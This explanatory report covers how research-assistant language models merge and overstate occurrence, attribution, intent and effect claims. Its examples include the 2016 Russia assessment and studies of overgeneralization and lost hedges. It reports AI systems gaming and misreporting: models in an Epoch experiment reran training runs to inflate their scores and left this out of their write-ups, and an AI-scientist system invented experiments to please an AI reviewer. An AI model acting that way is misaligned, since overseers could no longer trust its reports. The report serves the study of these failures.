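# Training research-assistant models to keep claim types and confidence levels separate

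## What are the four kinds of claim, and why does each need its own confidence level?

Many people now use research assistants that run on language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a very large body of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Someone who asks an assistant about a cyberattack or a bank run usually wants to know whether the event happened, who was behind it, what they were after, and what difference it made. These are four different claims, and the evidence for one can be overwhelming while the evidence for the next is thin. A fluent paragraph can easily make them sound equally certain.

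How a model words such a paragraph depends heavily on its training. In the first and longest stage, the model only learns to predict text. Developers then turn it into a usable assistant through post-training. They give it sample answers to imitate and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. A deep research agent is a model with search tools that looks for sources, reads them and writes a long cited report with little human help. If the scorer gives such a report a single score, that score doesn't show which claims were overstated.

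### What each claim rests on

An occurrence claim is that an event happened, such as that somebody copied a politician's emails and put them on the web. An attribution claim is about who or what carried out the event. (Journalists also use "attribution" for crediting a statement to whoever made it, but "sourcing" is clearer for that.) An intent claim is about what the actor was trying to achieve. An effect claim is that the event changed an outcome compared with what would have happened without it, which nobody observed.

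| Claim type | Question | Typical evidence | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Did it happen? | Logs, physical traces, records, independent witnesses | Nothing further |
| Attribution | Who or what did it? | Tools and habits that match a known actor, money trails, insiders | Occurrence |
| Intent | What was the actor trying to achieve? | Orders, private messages, a pattern of choices | Occurrence and attribution |
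| Effect | What changed because of it? | Experiments, comparison groups, repeated measurements | Occurrence |

The first three claims form a chain. An actor can't have carried out an event that never took place, or have had a purpose in doing something they didn't do. The effect claim depends only on the first claim, that the event took place. An engineer can estimate what a burst dam did to the town below without knowing whether the cause was sabotage or rust. But "The saboteurs ruined the town" combines an attribution claim with an effect claim, so it needs evidence for both.

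Investigators sometimes reason from intent back to attribution. A suspect who badly wanted the dam gone is more likely to have blown it up. This reasoning is legitimate, but the same fact then supports both the attribution and the intent, and a careless writer will count it twice.

### A worked example

Suppose a mayor's private emails appear online a month before a local election, and the mayor loses. The story going round is that a foreign intelligence service leaked the emails in order to unseat the mayor, and that the leak cost the mayor the election. Give the parts these probabilities:

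- Occurrence (someone really did leak the mayor's emails): 0.98.
- Attribution, given that the leak occurred: 0.85.
- Intent, given the leak and the actor: 0.60.
- Effect, given that the leak occurred: 0.30, whoever was behind it and whatever they wanted.

The probability that the leak occurred and the service did it is 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833. Adding the aim gives 0.833 × 0.60 ≈ 0.50. Adding the effect gives 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 0.15. So the full story has about a 15% chance of being true, even though its first claim is nearly certain.

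The other 85% of cases fall into four groups. In 2%, there was no leak. In about 15%, there was a leak but somebody else did it, and in 33% the service did it for some other reason. In the largest group, 35%, the story is right about the leak, the culprit and the motive, but the mayor would have lost anyway.

The last multiplication assumes that the effect is independent of actor and motive, which may be wrong. A service that set out to unseat the mayor might time the leak better than a bored teenager. Without that assumption, the four numbers only limit the probability of the full story to between 0 and 0.29. The upper limit is the probability of the effect claim by itself (0.98 × 0.30), since a story can't be more probable than its least probable part.

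No single figure can describe this accurately. "98%" would be right for the leak but far too high for the story, while "15%" would leave many readers doubting that there was a leak. It is also hard to check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such claims turn out true, when nobody can tell which claim a probability belongs to.

### Likelihood and analytic confidence

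US intelligence agencies have written rules for grading judgments like these. The current ones are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015); ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood, meaning how probable it is that something is true or will happen, must use one of two sets of seven terms:

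| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Judgments about the story of the mayor's emails fall into five of the seven bands. The emails were almost certainly leaked. The foreign service very likely leaked them, and there is a roughly even chance that it did so to unseat the mayor. The leak is unlikely to have decided the election, and it is very unlikely that every part of the story is true.

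Analytic confidence, unlike likelihood, concerns how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment are. Under ODNI's directive, it may be based on factors including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Either confidence or likelihood can be high without the other. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. A single anonymous tip might make it likely that an official took a bribe, but confidence in that judgment should be low because one more document could overturn it.

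For this reason, the directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. "We have moderate confidence that the service very likely leaked the emails" breaks this rule. A compliant version uses two sentences: "The service very likely leaked the emails. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because most of the evidence comes from one source." Experiments can test whether readers then use the two grades as the writer meant them.

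Analysts must also separate underlying information from assumptions and judgments. In attributing the leak, they have information that the intruder's software shares code with a tool the service used before. They assume that nobody else has the tool, and they judge that the service was responsible. That judgment no longer holds if the tool was for sale. The directive requires analysts to state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it, and to explain what would follow if it proved false.

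The directive does not, however, include the four claim types. Its rules apply to each "major analytic judgment", and the analyst decides where one judgment ends and the next begins. That decision mattered a great deal in a heavily disputed recent American intelligence assessment.

### The 2016 election assessment

In 2016, WikiLeaks and other sites published emails that hackers had taken from the Democratic National Committee (DNC) and from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. In December, President Obama ordered a review of the intelligence on Russian activity around the election. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, drafted the review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the declassified version on 6 January 2017, with a note on method at the front, as *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and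 Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017).

In the note, officials describe the attribution of a cyber operation as "a series of judgments": whether the incident was isolated, who likely carried it out, what the motives may have been, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it. Their use of "attribution" therefore covers part of what this report calls an intent claim. Even in the narrower sense, attribution involves several claims: that an intruder entered the DNC's network; that the intruder worked for Russian intelligence; that "Guccifer 2.0", who released stolen material and claimed to be an independent Romanian hacker, was a front for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service; and that President Putin ordered the campaign. Network logs may provide strong evidence for the first claim but very little for the last.

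On occurrence and attribution the agencies were firm. They wrote that Russian intelligence had access to DNC networks from July 2015 until at least June 2016. They had high confidence that the GRU had used Guccifer 2.0 and the site DCLeaks to release stolen data, and high confidence that Putin had ordered an influence campaign. On intent their grades were finer:

- All three agencies had high confidence that Russia wanted to undermine public faith in the US democratic process, and to denigrate Clinton and harm her electability and potential presidency.
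- All three also had high confidence that Putin and his government had developed "a clear preference" for Donald Trump.
- All three agreed that Putin and his government "aspired to help" Trump's chances when possible. For this judgment the CIA and FBI had high confidence and the NSA only moderate.

The second and third judgments are similar, but the third needs more evidence because a person can prefer a candidate without doing anything to help. Readers learn that the NSA thought less of the evidence than the CIA did, but they can't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable, because the published text attaches no likelihood term to the third judgment.

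The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference*, an internal review that Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, declassified in 2025, describes how the third judgment got its own confidence level. According to the reviewers, the first draft combined three aims in one finding: undermining faith in the democratic process, denigrating Clinton, and helping Trump win. On 19 December 2016, at the only meeting where the agencies went through the draft together, everyone was comfortable with "high confidence" for the first two aims, which were supported by several high-quality sources. The NSA and a few other participants were not comfortable with it for the third, because the source base was limited, corroboration was lacking, and a different reading was possible. The drafters then made the third aim a separate judgment, and the NSA settled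 on moderate confidence.

The reviewers agreed with the NSA about the confidence level. The assessment's own annex tied high confidence to good information from multiple sources, but for this judgment the authors had emphasized a single highly classified CIA report. One clause in it was so ambiguous that a senior CIA officer said "five people read it five ways", though the reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found the authors' reading the most consistent with it. Without that report, the judgment rested on the public behavior of Russian officials and state media, and on the reasoning that hurting one candidate in a two-person race helps the other. The reviewers thought this reasoning sensible but called it "an inference rather than fact". They also faulted the authors for omitting some credible reporting that suggested Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

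The reviewers wrote that the third judgment "struggled to stand on its own" once it was separated from the other two. The evidence for the other two had made it look stronger than it was when all three were in the same finding. This is the main argument for giving each claim its own grade, and it is unusually good evidence because the change happened inside one document, among people looking at much the same material. It also shows that four claim types are sometimes too few, since all three judgments were intent claims about the same actor.

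### The missing effect claim

The published assessment contains no effect claim. The agencies wrote that they "did not make an assessment" of whether the Russian campaign had changed the election result. ODNI's text explains that the intelligence agencies study foreign actors and do not analyze US political processes or public opinion. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told a Senate hearing the same week that his agencies could not gauge the campaign's effect on voters' choices, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. intelligence report doesn't say whether Russian hacking helped elect Donald Trump* (2017).

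When an effect hasn't been examined, it is easy to report it as absent or obvious. Trump said there had been "absolutely no effect on the outcome of the election", but PolitiFact pointed out that the agencies had not concluded this. Later in 2017, CIA director Mike Pompeo made the same mistake at a public event, according to Ynetnews. But Clapper, after leaving office, said in a 2018 interview that he thought the Russians had influenced the outcome.

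Answering the question takes a different kind of study. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans to their answers in surveys before and during the campaign. The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company that ran fake American accounts. Just 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to support Trump, saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 such posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media. The researchers compared each person's candidate preference in April with their eventual vote and found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in voting. They estimated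 that exposure had changed Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

The estimate concerns posts from a list of accounts and would be the same if somebody else had run them, so the claim about effect is independent of the claims about actor and motive. But Eady and colleagues stress that their data are observational and cannot firmly establish causation. They also studied only Twitter and did not examine the hacked emails. Their findings support the claim that Russian posts on Twitter probably moved few votes, but not the broader claim that Russia had no effect on the election.

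### One review, opposite verdicts

The CIA's reviewers criticized the rush (the main authors had less than a week to draft), the heavy involvement of agency heads, and the decision to append a summary of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified allegations about Trump that a former British spy had compiled. But they found much of the analysis robust and called the overall assessment "defensible", and their harshest criticism was of one judgment within it.

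Many news outlets and commentators applied one of the two verdicts to the whole assessment. NDTV's *Trump's CIA Backs 2016 Assessment That Putin Wanted Him to Win*, a Bloomberg story, applied the verdict "defensible" to the judgment the reviewers had marked down. An editorial in The Washington Times (2025) said the CIA had admitted that the assessment was "the product of political manipulation". The Federalist's *CIA Review Blasts John Brennan's Role In Launching Russian Collusion Hoax* (2025) treated the internal doubts that Brennan, the CIA director in 2016, had overridden as doubts about whether Russian interference occurred at all. In the review, those doubts concern the dossier and the claim about Putin's intent, that he wanted to help Trump.

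Writers confused intent with effect just as easily. Bulin's summary of the Bloomberg story for the Ukrainian site Babel, *In a new report, the CIA supports the conclusion that Russia helped…*, has a headline that ends "helped Trump win in 2016", but the text below it describes an aim. Specialists do this too. The subtitle of *The Unhidden Hand* (Curlee, 2026) refers to the president Russia "helped elect", but Curlee concedes in the second paragraph that nobody can know whether the help was decisive.

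Officials and commentators still dispute the wider matter. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, alleged in ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025) that Obama and his officials had conspired to manufacture the assessment. She relied on a report by the Republican majority staff of the House intelligence committee, who had concluded that Putin mainly wanted to undermine faith in US democracy and showed no preference between the candidates. The committee's Democrats called the accusation of treason baseless in their *Response to DNI Gabbard's Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (HPSCI Minority, 2025). In its own bipartisan review in 2018, the Senate intelligence committee found the analysis "sound" and free of political influence, NBC Boston reported. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning 'Russiagate'*, argues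 that later evidence, including the troll company's instructions to its staff, leaves no doubt that the operation favored Trump. She led one of the teams that analyzed the posts for the Senate committee, so she is also defending her own work. She adds that none of this means the operation succeeded.

Separating the claims shows that part of this quarrel is narrower than it sounds. The House staff presuppose in their findings that Russia held compromising material and was choosing when to release it. They deny only one claim about Putin's intent. The rest of the quarrel is about American officials. Ratcliffe made a claim about their intent when he wrote that Obama's officials had manipulated intelligence "all to get Trump", but the reviewers had weaker evidence for that than for a rushed process. They wrote that the timeline "raised questions about a potential political motive" and recorded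 that the officers who drafted the assessment consistently said they had not felt pressure to reach particular conclusions.

Prosecutors then began examining those officials' motives. Tucker reported in September (*Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation*, 2026) that Brennan had to appear before a Florida grand jury, and that he denies a separate allegation of lying to Congress. By late November, Litman thought the Justice Department might be quietly closing the conspiracy case (*The Grand Conspiracy's Grand Collapse*, 2026).

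Lack of space did not force the single verdicts. TRT World's *CIA challenges probe into Russia's support for Trump in 2016 election* (2025), which carried Reuters copy, reported in a few lines that the reviewers had found flaws, had not contested the conclusion about Putin's aim, and thought it deserved moderate confidence.

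## How do research assistants merge and overstate claims, and how often?

A report can contain overstated claims even when nearly all its numbers and dates are correct. Four kinds of overstatement are common, and the story of the mayor's leaked emails can illustrate each.

| What goes wrong | Supported version | Overstated version |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a strong claim spreads to a weak one beside it | Someone almost certainly leaked the emails, and there is a roughly even chance that the aim was to unseat the mayor. | Someone almost certainly leaked the emails to unseat the mayor. |
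| Scope widens from the sample to everyone | Most of the 200 voters who answered a survey in one suburb had heard of the leak. | Most voters have heard of the leak. |
| An interpretation becomes a finding | The leak came a month before the vote, which may point to a political motive. | The timing of the leak revealed a political motive. |
| Several weak sources add up to certainty | Three websites mention a second leak, and all three rely on the same anonymous post. | Multiple sources confirm a second leak. |

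Errors may start before the final draft, when a model drops a source or a hedge while passing notes from one stage of the work to the next. Models also present associations as causes and cite documents that don't support the claim. Of the four failures in the table, researchers have measured widening scope best and spreading confidence worst.

### Scope wider than the study

Most of the data on how often research assistants merge or overstate claims comes from summaries of scientific papers. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 of full medical articles. They called a conclusion "generalized" if it did at least one of three things: described a whole category without saying how many members it meant (what linguists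 call a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation.

Some of the changes look tiny. Researchers wrote that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. In a more important change, a medical team reported that a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb "was safe and could be performed successfully", but DeepSeek summarized it as "a safe and effective treatment option", adding a claim that the procedure works.

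Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with experts who had summarized the same 100 medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of new research for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the models' summaries as in the articles (95% interval 4.22 to 10.71), and 4.85 times as high as in the experts' summaries (3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect, so shortening a paper doesn't have to widen its claims.

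These are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In a separate set of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion, so the odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 65 did, so the odds were 65 to 35, or 1.86. The odds ratio is about 7.4, although 65% is only 3.25 times 20%. Peters and Chin-Yee describe the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which many readers will take for a ratio of percentages.

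The raw counts for those 100 medical abstracts show how much the models differ, and what happened when the request told them not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Generalized, plain request | Generalized, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
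| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely in every model that got both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and raised the odds overall by a factor of 1.90 (1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess at the reason. The request did not mention scope or tense, so a more specific one might still work. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%. None of the Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, so overgeneralizing isn't an inevitable result of how language models work.

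This method detects how claims are worded. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether a broader conclusion was warranted, and a present-tense claim may be reasonable after a large, well-run trial. The coding also has no category for causal claims. In one abstract, researchers wrote that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the change from association to cause is surely bigger.

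All ten models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on the models of late 2026. The closest study is *Generics in science communication* (2026), a survey in which models rated scientific conclusions and generics higher than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. This suggests that newer models still have the tendency, though the survey had them judge sentences rather than write summaries.

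Some of the overstatement may come from which parts of a paper the model reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, one model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. An assistant that can't get past a paywall would have only the abstract. Access to the full text doesn't prevent overstatement, though. In Peters and Chin-Yee's data, ChatGPT-4o's odds ratio was about 9 when it summarized abstracts and about 24 when it summarized full articles.

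Systems that check almost everything else can also make claims that are too broad. ScientistCrew is a team of 30 model agents that writes a paper from a folder of research code and results, and recomputes every number before including it. In *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), two people audited five finished papers by hand, two from this system and three from a single agent working alone. They found that one of 618 numbers was wrong and that one of 82 sentences with citations was only partly supported by its source. Of 179 sentences that made claims, they marked five as going beyond what the study had tested, and disagreed about a sixth.

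The overstated claims read like fair summaries. One paper opened with "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers" (label noise means wrong labels in the training data), but the study tested only one linear classifier, logistic regression. Another stated an average result as a general rule, although one setting in its table showed the opposite.

ScientistCrew has an agent that catches overstated claims by comparing each sentence with a ledger of claims that the data support. Nguyen and Bagci found that once the agent had linked a sentence to a true entry about logistic regression, it accepted the sentence even though the wording was broader than the entry. They then added a list of things the study had not tested, such as "linear classifiers" in general. With that list, the agent caught four of the five overreaching sentences, up from three, and flagged slightly fewer acceptable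 ones (21 of 173, down from 24). But they wrote the new rules after reading the human labels, so the improvement needs testing on new papers.

Nguyen and Bagci say that five sentences from five papers are too few to estimate a rate or compare the two systems. The sentences are still a reason to be cautious about tests that use planted errors. The original auditing agent had caught all six overclaims that the researchers planted in a paper, all three times, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models produce by themselves.

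### Interpretation presented as finding

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025, *Kosmos*) sorted 102 statements from three of these reports by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or a synthesis of the two. Scientists then tried to confirm each statement without seeing the code or papers behind it.

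| Origin of the statement | Statements | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) |
| Literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 (57.9%) |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) |

Mitchener and colleagues report percentages, and the counts given here are the only ones that fit them. Synthesis statements made up about a fifth of the sample but 8 of the 21 errors. The sample included only 19 synthesis statements, so their true accuracy is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 77%. Still, a reader who knows only the overall accuracy of 79.4% will trust synthesis statements too much, and people often read a report for those statements.

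In one run, Kosmos drew a conclusion that went further than its data. It analyzed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and not making more from scratch. The data did show the recycling pattern, which the researchers who collected them had also seen. But the dataset contained only the level of each chemical at one point in time. Ruling out new production requires measurements over time, so Mitchener and colleagues say that this part of the conclusion can't be definitive.

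Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, found cruder examples in their own system, which starts from a published paper, tries to improve on its method and writes up the result. They compared three of its papers with the underlying code and data. Even in these, each picked as the best of six for its project, the system described patterns that the figures did not show. When a method did better in a table, the system tended to add what they call "plausible but groundless explanations" of why. It also described side experiments it had never run, though its instructions forbade this.

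Miyai and colleagues give no rates, so these examples don't show how common the problem is. They did notice that feedback from an AI reviewer was one cause. When the reviewer criticized a draft for having too few ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Forbidding the agent to invent results did not stop this. Giving it well-organized summaries of the real experiments helped more, but did not solve the problem completely. In one project, papers with higher review scores than the chosen one contained more false numbers and claims. Training a model on scores like these would reward it for making things up.

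### Weak sources and strong verdicts

Several weak sources can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each website is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Three independent reports raise them to 27 to 1, or 96%. But if all three sites copied the same post, the probability is still 75%, and it is wrong to write that "multiple sources confirm" the claim.

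Overstated evidence strength has been measured less than overstated scope. The best example comes from medicine, where the evidence is weak because of the type of study. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 "frequently inflated evidence strength", but its discussion of the failures doesn't give a count. When asked whether a shoulder-blade operation improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 acknowledged in its explanation that there were no randomized trials and that all the data were observational. It still answered "yes", when the correct answer was "no evidence". Anyone who read only the verdict would have missed the caveat.

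GPT-5 also sometimes confused "no" (the treatment doesn't help) with "no evidence". Officials and commentators made the same mistake about the 2016 election when they took the agencies' silence on the effect of the Russian campaign to mean that the campaign had no effect.

### Confidence that spreads

None of these studies directly measures how often confidence in one claim raises the stated confidence in a claim next to it. An experiment by the research group Epoch AI comes fairly close, because the models' write-ups pair a true claim about what happened with an unsupported claim about why it happened.

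Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, giving each model 3,000 hours of chip time. Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human invention that neither model had seen, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score higher by luck, and they reported the inflated results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the scores, while Sol's write-up left them out.

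In the terms used for the mayor's emails, the occurrence claim, that a training run had reached a certain score, was true. The effect claim was that the new method had raised the score. The write-ups implied this by describing the methods in detail, although the methods did little. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. Someone checking such a write-up one sentence at a time might find nothing false.

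Owen and Bye are more careful about intent. They think the reruns were probably reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the task was for. The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Because their findings come from one task, they show that capable recent models can do this, but not how often.

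Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tried to measure the gap between how forcefully a text is written and how well it signals its evidence. He compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent models. An annotator marked rhetorical devices, such as groups of three and rhetorical questions, and two sorts of caution. "Genuine" markers tie a claim to evidence or limit its strength, as "some studies suggest" and "may" do. "Performed" hesitancy sounds cautious without doing either. With each count divided by the number of sentences, the score for a text is:

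divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) / (genuine markers + 1)

The models averaged 0.017, the non-experts 0.012 and the experts 0.009. The models showed performed hesitancy at twice the human rate, with about 0.114 markers per sentence against 0.057 for experts. They used 0.242 genuine markers per sentence, which falls between the non-experts' 0.182 and the experts' 0.283. A simple count of hedges would therefore make the models look fairly careful.

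The added 1 makes the formula less sensitive to evidence than it looks. An essay with no genuine markers would score only 28% higher than an otherwise identical one with the experts' average, so the score mostly reflects rhetoric and empty caution. It can't show whether a particular claim is too strong, because nobody compared the claims with their evidence. Bakhshi also used a model for the annotation and did not validate it against human coders. His result is a reason not to train a model merely to hedge more, because it could do so with uninformative phrases.

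### By claim type or only in total

None of these researchers sorted errors into occurrence, attribution, intent and effect. Mitchener and colleagues came closest, but they sorted statements by source, so a claim about what caused an outcome could fall under data analysis, literature or synthesis. Nguyen and Bagci separated numbers, citations, references and claims, and Peters and Chin-Yee separated three kinds of generalization. Invented explanations and inflated medical evidence are documented only through examples.

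The studies closest to everyday use mainly report overall error rates. One of the largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters, covering 18 countries and 14 languages, judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. According to the press release, reposted in beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, the assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time, and 20% of answers had major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing.

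The 45% can therefore include both an answer with a bad link and an answer that accuses the wrong person. The EBU and BBC list "over-confident tone" as an error in the toolkit that accompanies the study, but they put it under "operational issues", next to refusals and irrelevant language. Results had improved somewhat since a BBC study published in February 2025. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

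Epoch's tests on its own office work have the same limitation. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models by the standards the group applies to its staff, and the best two averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. A developer can't tell from such an average how much of the shortfall comes from overstated claims, or which claims those were.

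## How do a statement's source and hedge get lost on the way into a report?

Suppose the power fails across a city on Sunday night, and on Monday a newspaper writes, "Officials said the outage was probably deliberate." "The outage was deliberate" is an intent claim, and it implies that somebody caused the outage. The newspaper vouches only that officials said this, and it passes on their hedge, "probably". The date matters too, because the officials may have changed their minds by Thursday.

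A deep research agent rarely copies such a sentence straight into its report. It finds a passage, takes notes, perhaps stores them in memory, and then writes from what it has stored. In this invented example, something drops out at each step:

| Step | What the next step receives | What is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Officials said the outage was probably deliberate. | The date, and the earlier paragraph that named the officials |
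| Note-taking | Outage probably deliberate. | The speaker |
| Memory | The outage was deliberate. | The hedge |
| Drafting | The deliberate outage cut power to 40,000 homes. | Any sign that this is a claim someone could dispute |

By the last row, only an adjective expresses the claim about intent. Someone checking the sentence would probably look up the figure of 40,000 homes and find it correct. The citation would lead to a real article about the right outage, but the article doesn't support the claim about intent as strongly as the sentence states it.

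### Who commits to what

Linguists use the term "speaker commitment" for how far a speaker vouches for the truth of something. FactBank, a collection of news texts that Roser Saurí and James Pustejovsky published in 2009, has annotations that record this. Each annotation names a source, an event, and how firmly that source presents the event as real, for instance as certain, probable or unknown. An event can have several annotations, one for each source. This is called event factuality annotation, although annotators record how the text presents an event and don't check whether it happened.

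The writer always counts as a source. Some verbs bring in another one. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) gives "say" and "know" as examples, and "want" as a verb that doesn't. "The mayor wants the plant to close" tells readers about a wish, but not whether the mayor thinks the plant will close. Applied to the newspaper's sentence, the scheme gives roughly this:

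| Source | Event | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper | Officials made a statement | Certain |
| The newspaper | Somebody caused the outage on purpose | Unknown |
| The officials, according to the newspaper | Somebody caused the outage on purpose | Probable |

The officials are a "nested" source, because readers know their view only through the newspaper. An assistant that rewrites the last row as "the outage was probably deliberate" presents the officials' commitment to the claim as its own.

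In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) asked seven language models to produce FactBank's annotations from written guidelines, without training on the task. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers it found. An answer counted as correct only if source, event and commitment all matched. The better of two set-ups used a separate program to pick out the events first. Its best F1 was 78.9% for the writer's own commitments and 25.3% for nested sources.

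The second figure makes the models look worse at following reported speech than they are. Murzaku and Rambow list 326 errors for DeepSeek R1, the best model on nested sources, and 150 of them concerned which words count as events, which FactBank decides by complicated rules. Another 123 were mistakes about the source, often because the model named the writer instead of the person quoted. The remaining 53 were mistakes about how firmly the source was committed to the statement. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

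### Retrieval and note-taking

A search tool often returns a short extract, which may begin after the sentence that identifies the officials. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that extracts seldom lose necessary context, but that notes drawn from several documents are much less reliable.

Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source research systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among several agents, which are models with separate jobs such as searching, taking notes or assembling the report. The researchers compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received, so they could tell new mistakes from inherited ones. They counted a statement as a mistake if the material didn't fully support it or if its citation was missing or incomplete. They counted an extract as a mistake if cutting it from its source had removed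 necessary context.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summary of everything a search returned | 62.0% | – | – |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Unsupported statements made up 79% of the mistakes in AI-Q's research notes and 92% in MS-Agent's. Weak models can't fully explain this, because MS-Agent's search agent runs on GPT-5 nano, the weakest model it uses, and that agent's summaries of single documents had the lowest error rate in the table. Combining documents seems harder than summarizing one. If one article quotes officials and another quotes a power engineer, the note-taker has to keep track of who said what, and a note that merges the quotes may not name either speaker.

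A model, GPT-5 mini, applied these labels and agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences. Hirsch and colleagues didn't count lost hedges separately, so their figures show where unsupported statements arise but not how many of them were originally hedged.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that conversational hedges tended to become rarer when a model condensed the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. When the system retrieved passages from the transcript, conversational hedges and hedges overall fell significantly, while formal hedges did not change significantly. An official who hedges casually in an interview may therefore sound surer in a report than one who hedges in a written statement.

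### Memory

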